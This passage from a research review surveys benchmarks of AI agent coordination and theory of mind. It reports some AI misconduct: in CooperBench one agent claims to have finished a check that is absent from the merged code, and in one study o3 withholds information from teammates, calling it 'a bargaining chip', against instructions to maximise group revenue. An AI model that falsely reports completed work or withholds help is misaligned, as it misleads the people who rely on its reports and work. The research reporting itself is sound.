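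The later conference version adds two further checks. Pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for agents. Khatua and colleagues also found that the best models, working in pairs, failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone. Splitting the work therefore lowers people's success rate only a little, and weak programming cannot explain most of the drop for agents.

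Newer models show a similar gap between one agent and two on ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 paired requests from Mediratta and colleagues. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests solved 86% of the complementary pairs, which must share an interface, and 62% of the contradictory pairs, which call for conflicting edits. When it could run the tests, it solved 100% of the complementary pairs and 98% of the contradictory ones. Two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, solved 57% and 16%. The open-weight models in the study, GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash Next, averaged 72% and 60% alone, and 53% and 19% in parallel.

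In 57% of the complementary pairs, the agents arrived at compatible interfaces without any contact, much as the programs in Tiny Hanabi shared an alphabetical code. Agents rarely manage this with contradictory requests, because a solution has to accommodate a change that the agent doesn't know about. Telling agents that a partner existed made no significant difference, and a shared file or message service recovered only a small part of the loss, even though communication ought to help most with contradictory requests. Communicating also used more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

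### Why the messages did not help

Khatua and colleagues ran CooperBench with and without the messaging tool and found no significant difference in success, even though agents used the tool for up to 20% of their actions. Messages reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, so agents could avoid editing the same lines of code, but the resulting programs still often failed.

To find out why, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each one a main cause:

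- **Wrong expectations (42%).** One agent clearly states its plan, and its partner carries on as if that work will not exist. In one run, an agent said where it would define a set of global filters, and its partner, which had promised to use them, wrote code that took no account of the change.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent promises something and doesn't deliver it. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code contained no check.
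- **Poor communication (26%).** Agents send vague or late messages, or leave questions unanswered. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred, got no reply, and both went ahead on different assumptions.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange showing that agents can fail to coordinate even when a message is clear. One agent warned that the merge would fail if its partner added both a shared header and the first agent's code. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including both.

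The percentages depend on judgement and a small sample, and one failure can fit several categories. For example, an agent that breaks a promise also leaves its partner with a wrong expectation. In the conference version, Khatua and colleagues merged commitments and expectations and added a category for trouble using version-control tools, which track and merge changes to code. Some failures that look social may therefore come from poor use of tools. An earlier analysis of failures in multi-agent systems by Cemri and colleagues (2025), which Khatua and colleagues cite, also identified misalignment between agents as a major category.

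Mediratta and colleagues found much the same in ParallACT. Agents usually discussed the right subject, such as the interface they had to share, but they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then built something else.

Successful pairs in CooperBench made promises specific enough to prevent conflicting edits. For example, one agent claimed lines 68 to 84 of a file, and its partner promised to insert code only after line 84. Other agents proposed two complete ways to divide the work and asked their partner to choose. These exchanges were rare, and better prompts helped only marginally. The researchers told Stanford HAI that models will need training that rewards coordination.

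Khatua and colleagues also suggest a reason for the wrong expectations, though they did not test it. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But a CooperBench agent has to rely on such claims because it can't see its partner's copy of the code.

### A world built around joint tasks

CooperBench scores coordination once, at the merge. In ALEM, the survival game described earlier, a warrior, a forager and a miner need each other throughout an episode of up to 10,000 turns. Tessera and colleagues classify the dependencies between two agents' actions by the time that separates them:

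Δt = |*t* − *t*′|

Here *t* and *t*′ are the turns on which the two agents act. When Δt is large, one agent might gather wood for a pickaxe that another uses to mine stone much later. In a handover, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a few turns. In a simultaneous task, such as the tree that needs two agents at once, Δt is zero.

Many games generate a new map for each episode but keep the same joint tasks, so agents can succeed with a fixed routine. ALEM generates new joint tasks as well. A program sets which trees, ores and monsters need several agents, how many they need, and whether those agents must act together or in sequence. The agents learn these requirements from their observations.

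The difficulty depends on one number, α. An agent always succeeds at its own role's tasks, but at another role's tasks it succeeds with probability 1 − α. On the Hard setting α is 0.9, so a forager who tries to craft a pickaxe, which is the miner's job, succeeds one time in ten. Raising α from 0.3 (Easy) to 0.9 also shortens the longest handover window from 17 turns to 6. The number of joint tasks stays the same, but more of them require all three agents.

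Teams earn rewards for 93 achievements, each counted once per episode. The base score covers ordinary achievements such as collecting iron, and the coordination score covers joint ones. Each score is a percentage of the maximum reward for that type of achievement. The table shows results on Hard for teams of three copies of one model, along with the comparison teams.

| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
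|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.7 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Mean of all 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Scripted policy that sees everything | 7.3 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
| Three people, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

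The 13 models, all from April 2026 or earlier, averaged about 6% of the maximum reward at every difficulty level. That average understates their competence, because no team comes near the maximum. On Hard, even a hand-written program that saw the whole map and controlled all three characters reached only 11.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had never trained in the game, beat that program and matched agents that had trained in it for a billion steps. On Easy, the trained agents beat Gemini, 21.4% to 18.1%.

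The human team was three of the researchers, who talked throughout and took turns at one keyboard. They stopped after 455 turns with everyone alive. Their coordination score was only slightly above Gemini's, and most of their lead came from ordinary achievements. They used less than a twentieth of the available turns, so a longer session might have widened the gap. But one session by people who designed the game is only a rough guide to human ability.

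GPT-5.4 is the clearest case of a capable model that coordinates badly. It had the second-highest base score but a lower coordination score than the much smaller Gemma 4 26B. It made more trades than any other model (48.9 per evaluation, compared with Gemini's 29.3) but revived fallen partners about half as often as Gemini. A model can evidently help its partners often and still complete few joint tasks.

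Simultaneous tasks with no solo option were especially hard. Gemini earned 18% of the reward for them, and the next-best models earned 9%. Construction was harder still, because a team must gather materials and then meet at the site. Gemini earned 7% of the construction reward, no other model earned more than 2%, and the trained agents earned nothing. The difficulty setting hardly affected the models' average, but the trained agents' total fell from 21.4% on Easy to 15.3% on Hard. Tessera and colleagues infer that most models coordinate too unreliably for harder conditions to make much difference.

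To compare the game with solo play, the researchers also ran Gemma 4 31B in simpler versions of the same world. Its base score was 12.8% alone, 11.4% in a team without roles or joint tasks, 10.1% with roles added, and 7.3% in the full game on Hard. The researchers take this decline as evidence that coordination adds difficulty. However, part of the last drop may reflect time that agents chose to spend on joint tasks. When Gemma played the full game without instructions on joint tasks, its base score was 10.1% and its coordination score was 0.7%. With the instructions, its base score fell to 7.3%, but its coordination score rose to 8.8% and its total score rose from 6.1% to 8.0%.

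### When messages do help

Messages mattered a great deal in ALEM, unlike in CooperBench. Without them, Gemini's coordination score on Hard fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8% to 3.8%. Their base scores changed much less. Tessera and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label a sample of the messages by purpose. Gemini coordinated timing in 36% of its messages and Gemma in 22%. Gemini also proposed joint targets and assigned actions to teammates more often than Gemma did. In one game, Gemini's warrior picked a tree that needed three agents, gave each a side to stand on, and told them to wait until everyone was ready. Both models rarely asked questions (fewer than 2% of messages).

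The two environments differ in what agents can check. On every turn, an ALEM agent sees where its teammates are and how many agents a target needs. If a joint action fails, the team finds out at once and can try again. CooperBench agents work in separate copies of the code and stop before anyone tests the merged version. ParallACT partly supports this explanation. When Mediratta and colleagues had two agents take turns on the same copy, so that the second could see what the first had done, the pairs succeeded on around half of the tasks. That is below the solo rate but far above the 16% that parallel Opus agents managed on contradictory requests. But taking turns also removes the problem of acting at the same time, so visibility may not fully explain the higher success rate.

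Private notes helped only Gemini. Without them, its coordination score fell to 13.1%, while Gemma's barely changed. Gemini wrote ordered plans, sometimes turn by turn, in 69% of its notes, compared with 33% for Gemma. Gemma mostly recorded its position and status, which the next observation would have included anyway. Reducing reasoning lowered both models' base and coordination scores. Gemini's coordination score fell to 9.7% on its lowest reasoning setting, and Gemma's fell to 5.5% with reasoning switched off.

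### Teams of different models

The previous section's cross-play results raise the question of whether talking lets different models work together. Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams of three models on Hard and compared each team's scores with the average its models got when playing with their own copies. All six teams had lower coordination scores than that average, by 3.3 percentage points overall, though five had higher base scores.

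Mismatched habits could explain the loss, but so could a weak member. A task that needs three agents fails if any one of them is late, so a mixed team might perform like its weakest member rather than its average one. One team combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with two Gemma models. With Gemini as the miner, it scored 8.6% for coordination, which fits this explanation because the two Gemma models score 8.8% and 9.5% when teamed with their own copies. With Gemini as the warrior, the same three models scored only 5.0%, lower than any of them scores with its own copies. A weak member doesn't explain that result. Either the assignment of roles also matters, or the result is due to chance, which is possible because each team played only ten games.

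### Helping when it costs nothing

All of these tasks require skill as well as willingness to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes nearly all the need for skill. Ten copies of a model start with 100 pieces of information divided among them and play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Sending is free, and the sender keeps a copy. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue.

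The best policy for each agent is to request everything it needs, send everything others request, and submit immediately. Since pieces requested in one round are ready to use in the next, each agent can finish its two tasks every two rounds, which gives 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program following this policy finished 204, slightly more because information spreads during the game.

To find out why models fell short, the researchers automated either the requests or the replies. A model mainly has to answer requests when those are automated, and only has to ask and submit when the replies are. The first three columns below give tasks completed as a percentage of the program's 204. The last column gives the share of requests that agents answered truthfully in the normal game, which can exceed 100% when they also send pieces unasked.

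| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 108.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 87.7 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 65.9 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 60.1 |
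| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 77.0 |

o3 completed a third as many tasks as its weaker relative o3-mini. Across the eight models, a public ranking of general ability had almost no correlation with the results (*r* = 0.16). Eight models are too few to show that no relation exists, since a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8 would be compatible with that figure. The comparison does show that a stronger model can make a worse team.

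Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini could do the work but withheld information. The evidence is strongest for o3, which did well once replies were automatic. In 39% of its private reasoning entries, o3 discussed withholding information or using it as leverage. It called one piece "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no trading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote nothing like this. The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in the normal game. Its score collapsed only when the system sent requests for every missing piece in every round. Difficulty handling so many requests would explain that pattern at least as well as unwillingness.

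Small changes raised the scores. A bonus worth 10% of a task's value for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output. Spelling out the three-step policy doubled GPT-5 mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. Because a plain instruction to send what others ask for helped this much, o3 seems more likely to have misread a general request to cooperate than to have been set on bargaining. Hiding other agents' earnings helped several weaker models but cut Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%, perhaps because that model had used the information to track the group's progress. All eight models date from 2025, so we can't tell from this study whether newer ones hold back in the same way.

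### When a team does better

Adding agents to closely linked work tends to lower the success rate. On 46 CooperBench tasks, Khatua and colleagues saw success fall from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some decline was inevitable, because every feature has to work. But if features failed independently, success would have been about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so the actual fall was steeper. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents on physical tasks in simulation, average success fell less, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable, and weaker models accounted for more of the drop.

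Teams have done better on long projects with many separate parts. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten software projects to single agents and to teams of eight, using GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They grouped the requirements into "contracts", each complete only if every test in it passes on the shared version of the code. Single agents completed 8% of the contracts and ordinary teams 16%, but the ordinary teams used 13 times as many tokens, which could explain their advantage. A more structured team, in which fixed code chose most of the next actions, completed 14% with only about a quarter more tokens than the single agent. This suggests that a team's advantage need not come only from using more tokens, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

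The projects let teams work in parallel, since some agents could test, review and integrate code while another wrote it. Single agents had the highest share of accepted changes (86%) but completed the fewest contracts, so their accepted changes often didn't become part of a finished product. Mediratta and colleagues mention that large teams of agents have also worked together on proof search. This problem suits a team because a proof can be divided into smaller statements, each of which a program can check independently of the others.

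Relic adds a way for teams to agree on working rules that the software then enforces. Team members propose these rules after something goes wrong, such as a requirement that someone review any change to an interface. Teams with these rules completed 20% of contracts, compared with 14% for the structured team without them. Du and colleagues then gave finished rules to new agents on new projects. The agents passed 25% of the tests without any rules, 35% with the rules as text to read, and 41% when the software also enforced them. The increase from 35% to 41% is the most relevant to CooperBench's broken commitments, because both groups had read the same rules but only one could ignore them.

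On CooperBench, Relic pairs completed 28 of 47 tasks and a solo agent using the same model completed 26. The coordination gap disappeared, but a difference of two tasks is no evidence that pairs are better. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) shows how easily such differences can mislead. It reports a seemingly significant effect of one coordination method in a single set of runs (*p* = 0.012), then withdraws the finding because the effect was no longer significant when repeat runs were included (*p* = 0.316).

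Relic pairs also completed 79% of CooperBench as a whole, after Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. That score can't be compared with GPT-5's 25% to measure progress, because the set of tasks and the scaffold both changed. The exclusions are also hard to reconcile with human pairs solving nine tasks in ten, unless the people worked on a selected subset or the faults arose in the newer setup. If the tasks are broken for everyone, they lower both solo and paired scores. The original finding that pairs succeed about half as often as a solo agent would then still hold, though both success rates would be too low.

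## Can models work out what another agent knows and believes?

The wrong expectations behind many CooperBench failures could come from weak theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, know and intend, and to use this to predict their behaviour. The simplest way to test it is to give a model a story and ask what a character knows or believes. Psychologists have tested children this way since the 1980s, and AI researchers have borrowed their stories.

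### Orders of belief and the Sally–Anne test

In the Sally–Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used with children in 1985, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who answers from their own knowledge says the box.

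The test works only because Sally is wrong. If Anne had left the marble alone, "the basket" would be both where Sally thinks it is and where it really is, so the answer would not show which one the child had in mind. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) requires any test of theory of mind to distinguish belief from reality in this way, and also requires that no simpler process be enough to find the answer.

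Young children usually fail this test. In an earlier version by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983), a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds.

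Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief. A belief about someone else's belief is second-order, and the nesting can continue. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a story in which Anna spills water on Joe's shirt and goes to find tissues. Joe dries the shirt with a handkerchief, and Anna secretly watches him through a crack in the door.

| Order | Who believes what |
|---|---|
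| None (fact) | The shirt is dry |
| First | Anna believes that the shirt is dry |
| Second | Joe believes that Anna believes that the shirt is wet |
| Third | Anna believes that Joe believes that she believes the shirt is wet |

When Anna returns without tissues, Joe realises that she knows, and his second-order belief changes. Agents that share work need to track both first- and second-order beliefs. A coding agent has to know what its partner believes about the code and, after making a promise, what its partner expects it to do.

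### Kosinski's report and Ullman's alterations

In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 false-belief items similar to the Sally–Anne test. Two GPT-3.5 models did about as well as children aged 7 to 10. Nobody had trained the models for this task, and Kosinski inferred that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously as the models learned language.

Tomer Ullman replied the same year by making small changes to the stories. Van Duijn and colleagues give an example in which the cupboards in Maxi's kitchen have transparent doors. Maxi can now see the chocolate in the green cupboard, so the right answer changes to the green cupboard even though the story is almost the same. Models' accuracy dropped sharply on alterations of this kind. Ullman and those who agreed with him concluded that the models had learned the usual pattern of the story and were not reasoning about beliefs. Natalie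 Shapira and colleagues (2023) made the same argument and compared the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language.

The alterations matter because anyone who always names the place where the object started will pass the standard versions of both tests without thinking about beliefs. That rule fails when the doors are transparent. But a failure on the altered story is harder to interpret, because a reader who skims past the word "transparent" would give the same wrong answer. Experimenters need people's scores on the altered items to know how much of the drop in scores is specific to models.

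### A test built from conversations

Written stories can also give away the answer. Kim and colleagues give the example of a narrator who states that Carlos did not see the apple move and so does not know where it is. They based FANToM on conversations, in which speakers rarely state such things outright. A language model wrote 256 conversations with characters who come and go, and human workers checked the conversations. In one, Kailey leaves to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever.

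The researchers ask about each such gap in six ways. They ask what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, once as an open question and once with two options. They ask for a list of the characters who could name the breed, then ask a yes-or-no question about each character. They also state the breed and ask who knows it, in the same two forms. Every answer depends on who was present. The wrong answers to the belief questions share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, so a model that only matches words will answer that Kailey believes the dog is a golden retriever.

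People answered every question correctly in 87.5% of the question sets. The best model, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that reasoned step by step, did so in 26.6%, and an October run of the same model did so in 14.8%. The June version still scored about 90 out of 100 on the yes-or-no questions about who knew a stated fact. Kim and colleagues call such isolated successes "illusory" and conclude that theory of mind had not yet emerged in these models.

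The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human figure comes from only 32 sets, and people answered three forms of question, while models had to get five right. All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies small errors. A model that is right 80% of the time on each of five questions, with independent errors, gets a whole set right only 33% of the time. But a model that had worked out who was in the room should not make independent errors, because that one fact determines all the answers. Even after training on other FANToM conversations, a small model called Flan-T5-XL remained inconsistent. It matched people on individual question types but got only 53.7% of the sets entirely right.

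### Have the models already read the tests?

A model can pass a published test because the test items appeared in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ToMBench*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an example of the Sally–Anne test. Both produced the original story with trivial changes and the correct answer. Passing the classic version is therefore almost no evidence that a model can work out what another agent believes.

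Chen and colleagues therefore wrote 2,860 new questions covering eight types of task. GPT-4 averaged 75.3% and 20 graduate students averaged 85.4%, but GPT-4 scored higher than the students on false-belief stories. The researchers doubt that this result shows human-level ability, because even newly written false-belief stories follow a fixed template in which one person moves something, another doesn't see it, and the question is where the second person will look.

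GPT-4 did much worse on a less familiar kind of question. In one example, a robot called Tinklo lives on a space station with no plants and knows nothing about them. It sways from side to side and sometimes bends to the ground. The question is what Tinklo might be imitating, and the options include a sunflower in the wind, a person smelling a rose and a robot picking something up. Only the last is possible, because Tinklo can't imitate something it has never heard of. People got 93.3% of such questions right, while two versions of GPT-4 got 26.7% and 3.3% right in English.

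Psychologists judge children by the same kind of answers, and nobody observes a child's beliefs directly either, so defenders of the tests have some grounds for calling it a double standard to dismiss those answers when they come from a model. But an answer is weaker evidence when there is another easy way to produce it, and a model, unlike a four-year-old, may have read the test and its answer many times. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this as a problem of construct validity, meaning that a test that measures an ability in people may measure something else in a model.

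A stronger reply is that newer tests block the shortcuts. ExploreToM, from Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2024), uses a search program to find belief stories that models get wrong. According to van Duijn and colleagues, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on it, and training on similar stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. So models can learn the task, but a high score from a model trained on such stories is again ambiguous. People learn from examples too, so the training itself is not the problem. The important test is whether the model still answers correctly when a small change in the story alters what a character knows.

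### What frontier models get right and wrong

CogToM is the broadest of these tests, with 46 task types and 8,513 questions in Chinese and English. Tong and colleagues gave it to 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. Each model had to choose one of four options without writing out any reasoning. Accuracy rose from about 50% for the Llama 2 models to more than 80% for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max.

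Models did best on emotions, desires and non-literal language such as sarcasm and white lies, where most scores fell between 80% and 95%. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions, such as those of a boy who laughs along while his classmates laugh at his essay. Task types that earlier benchmarks already covered are nearly saturated, with average accuracy clustered above 90%. Models scored about 15 percentage points lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones, but that average includes the oldest models, so the gap may differ for the best ones.

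GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on CogToM's See-Know task, which tests whether a model can infer what characters know from what they have perceived. Children typically master this inference early, and agents need it in a text environment, where each agent receives a different observation. GPT-5.1 had generated most of CogToM's questions and draft answers, which people then checked, so any resulting bias should have raised its score.

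The worst results came from questions about what someone sees from another position. In one question, four objects stand at the corners of a table, and the reader has to choose the arrangement a person on the left would see. People find these questions easy, but the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. One of the wrong options is the reader's own view, and a model that kept choosing it would score below chance. The failure may come more from having to rotate a layout without writing out the steps than from difficulty understanding other minds.

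Some of CogToM's other difficult questions have debatable answers. One asks what a blind person would think when they hear a rain stick, an instrument that sounds like rain. The models averaged about 50% on this type of question, but the human annotators agreed with each other on only 71% of the drafts. The researchers then revised or removed the faulty drafts.

Letting the models reason might raise some of these scores, but earlier results give little reason to expect a large general gain. Step-by-step prompting almost never improved results on ToMBench. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues in which accuracy on three theory-of-mind tests tended to fall as models reasoned longer.

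*GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on groups as well as individuals. Its 240 scenarios combine dialogue, characters' private thoughts and an image, although removing the image lowered GPT-4o's score by only about two percentage points. Many involve traps such as the Abilene paradox, in which everyone privately dislikes a plan but supports it because they assume the others want it.

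| Subject of the question | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's beliefs | 91.7 | 76.7 | 78.9 |
| One person's desires | 90.5 | 74.1 | 77.1 |
| One person's intentions | 88.4 | 72.3 | 73.9 |
| Hidden tension in the group | 89.4 | 50.5 | 53.1 |
| Effects of hierarchy and rules | 90.1 | 56.9 | 59.7 |
| What the group will do | 89.2 | 45.0 | 48.3 |
| Why it turned out that way | 88.1 | 61.0 | 64.2 |

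The questions on hierarchy and on causes require written answers, which GPT-5 graded against experts' answers. The others are multiple choice with one or more correct options, and a model scores only if it selects every correct option and no others. Random guessing would earn 6.7%, so even 45% is far above chance.

Tang and colleagues classified 100 mistaken predictions that GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B made about group outcomes. In 48% of GPT-4o's errors and 61% of Qwen's, the model expected the group to agree smoothly on a sensible decision. The researchers infer that models add up individual intentions and overlook social pressure. They also suggest that safety training may make models reluctant to predict destructive outcomes. The choice of scenarios may also contribute to these errors, because the designers built them around points where straightforward reasoning fails. A model that expects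 sensible agreement would do better on ordinary meetings.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both date from late 2025, and newer models may have closed some of these gaps.

### What a pass licenses

A correct answer to the original Sally–Anne story is almost no evidence that a model can track beliefs, because the model could have memorized the answer. Correct answers to new stories are better evidence, especially when the stories come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is transparent. If the model also answers consistently when the experimenter rephrases the question, it is reasonable to conclude that the model can track beliefs in short texts of that kind.

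That conclusion does not extend to theory of mind in general. GPT-4 outscored students on false-belief tasks but failed on Tinklo, and GPT-5.1 recognised hidden emotions far more reliably than it worked out what characters had seen. Passing a test also does not show that a model reaches its answer the way a person does, a question van Duijn and colleagues leave open.

Agents also face conditions that these tests remove. The models in FANToM did noticeably worse when they received the whole conversation instead of the relevant excerpt, and an agent's history can be much longer than that conversation. An agent has to consider what its partner knows without being prompted, and then act on its conclusion. This ability is called functional theory of mind, and question-and-answer tests don't measure it.

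## Do agents use what they know about others when they act?

In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent always plays rock should soon start playing paper. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 rounds against such an opponent. Several models predicted the opponent's next move almost perfectly but still chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often.

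Riemer and colleagues introduced the term functional theory of mind for the ability to act on predictions of others' behaviour, which these models lacked. They call the ability to make those predictions literal theory of mind. We assume that people act on their predictions, so we can learn something about how a person will behave by testing what they predict. A language model may predict its partner's behaviour and then choose a move that doesn't fit the prediction, so experimenters have to measure both.

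### Predicting rock without playing paper

The literal score is the percentage of the partner's moves that the model predicts correctly. The functional score is the regret, which is the reward the agent missed by not playing the best reply to that particular partner:

Δ = Σₜ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the agent's reward in round *t*, and r\*ₜ is what the best policy against that partner would have earned. Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret of a hypothetical player who best responds to the model's own predictions. The partner played the same move in every round, either rock, paper or scissors. With 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the regrets correspond to the following scores out of 100.

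| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Score if it followed its predictions | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 95 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 88 | 14 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 95 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 46 | 93 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 96 | 92 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash equilibrium is to choose the three moves at random and equally often. This protects a player against even the cleverest opponent, but against one that has played rock fifty times in a row, it gives up nearly all the points the player could win by choosing paper.

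The later Llama 3 70B did better but still fell short of the learning program, which uses only a record of past moves. Llama 3 scored about 79 when it reasoned step by step, about 76 when the prompt stated the partner's next move, and 85 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. Long prompts seem to be part of the problem. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the model knew the partner's next move, removing either the history or the payoff table cut its regret by more than two-thirds.

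The DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason at length, shows the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly against a partner whose moves it predicted badly. But it scored only about 9 in rock-paper-scissors against a partner that followed a tit-for-tat rule, responding to earlier moves.

These results support the claim that an agent can have either ability without the other. They also raise the question of whether "functional theory of mind" is a good name, since the learning program has no concept of a mind yet does better on it than nearly all the models. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by the problem it solves, not by how the agent solves it. A high functional score therefore shows that an agent adapts to its partner, which is what matters for coordination, but not that it attributes beliefs to anyone.

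Larger models have shown the same gap. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Akata and colleagues (2025) with Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. The fair solution over many rounds is to take turns. GPT-4 could state this when asked, but didn't do it during play.

### Is the gap permanent?

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, used the same tasks to measure whether agents can tell what others know and whether they use that knowledge when they act. Two to four agents share a simulated house, but each can enter only some rooms, knows only some facts and can send only a few messages. In a typical task, one agent knows which cabinet an object must go in, and a teammate has to put it there. At the end, the experimenters ask each agent what another agent knows. They kept only tasks that agents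 could complete when everyone had all the information, so that trouble moving around the house would not explain the failures.

On the hard set, none of seven models completed any task in all three attempts. Gemini-Pro succeeded on 63.3% of the belief questions but completed the task in only 6.7% of attempts. But on the standard set, Gemini-Flash completed tasks more often (42.5%) than it succeeded on the belief questions (27.5%), as did Gemini-Pro. The gap on the hard set is large partly because the program that wrote the tasks worked mainly from examples that leading models had failed. A task also requires a series of correct decisions, while a belief question requires one answer.

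Juneja and colleagues read 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent sent the cabinet's identity only after its teammates had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. In another, an agent opened a fridge as planned but never told the teammates who needed to know. These failures resemble the late messages in CooperBench, though *ToMAS* (2026) cautions that some coordination failures come from protocols, tools or system design rather than mistakes about a partner's beliefs.

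A newer kind of test puts the agent inside the Sally–Anne story. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), the agent's goal is to make Sally hold a false belief, rather than to predict where she will look. The agent can't talk to her, so it has to send her out of the room before it moves the marble. Some goals involve second-order beliefs, and the longest tasks combine three goals.

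GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform people. Most models found it harder to bring about a false belief than to answer questions about one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times lower when it had to bring about the belief, but the researchers could not confirm any difference for GPT-5. The gap between knowing and doing is therefore not fixed across language models. However, the characters in this test only watch what happens and go where the agent sends them, so the agent never has to predict another agent's choice.

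### Four words and two professions

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Epistemic (A)symmetry Schelling Task (EAST), which consists entirely of predicting a partner's choice. Two copies of a model see the same four words in different orders and must pick the same word without talking. Each copy has a profession. One word belongs to the first player's profession, one belongs to the second player's, one is loosely related to both, and one is a common word related to neither. The conditions differ in who knows whose profession, but both players always know whose profession the other knows.

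Suppose that the first player is a tailor, the second is a surgeon, and the words are *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*.

| Who knows what | Expected choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | *stitches* | It suits both professions and favours neither |
| The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the partner | *scalpel* | The surgeon can't work out *fabric* or *stitches*, so the tailor must accommodate the surgeon |
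| Neither knows the other's profession | *bicycle* | Both must ignore their own profession and look for a word that would stand out to anyone |

The second condition is hardest for the tailor, who has to set aside both their own word and the shared one because the surgeon has no reason to choose either. The surgeon has to realise that a partner who knows the surgeon's profession will probably choose *scalpel*.

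Rocca and colleagues ran 14 models through ten such scenarios, with three conditions and three prompts, for 1,260 games in total. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choices almost every time in the first two conditions. The other models were mostly small or medium-sized, including the Gemma family, Llama 3.1 8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. In the second condition, these models agreed on the expected word around 20–30% of the time, which is far below Gemini's rate but above the one in sixteen that two players would reach by choosing at random. They usually failed because the tailor chose *fabric* or *stitches*, as though the surgeon knew who the tailor was.

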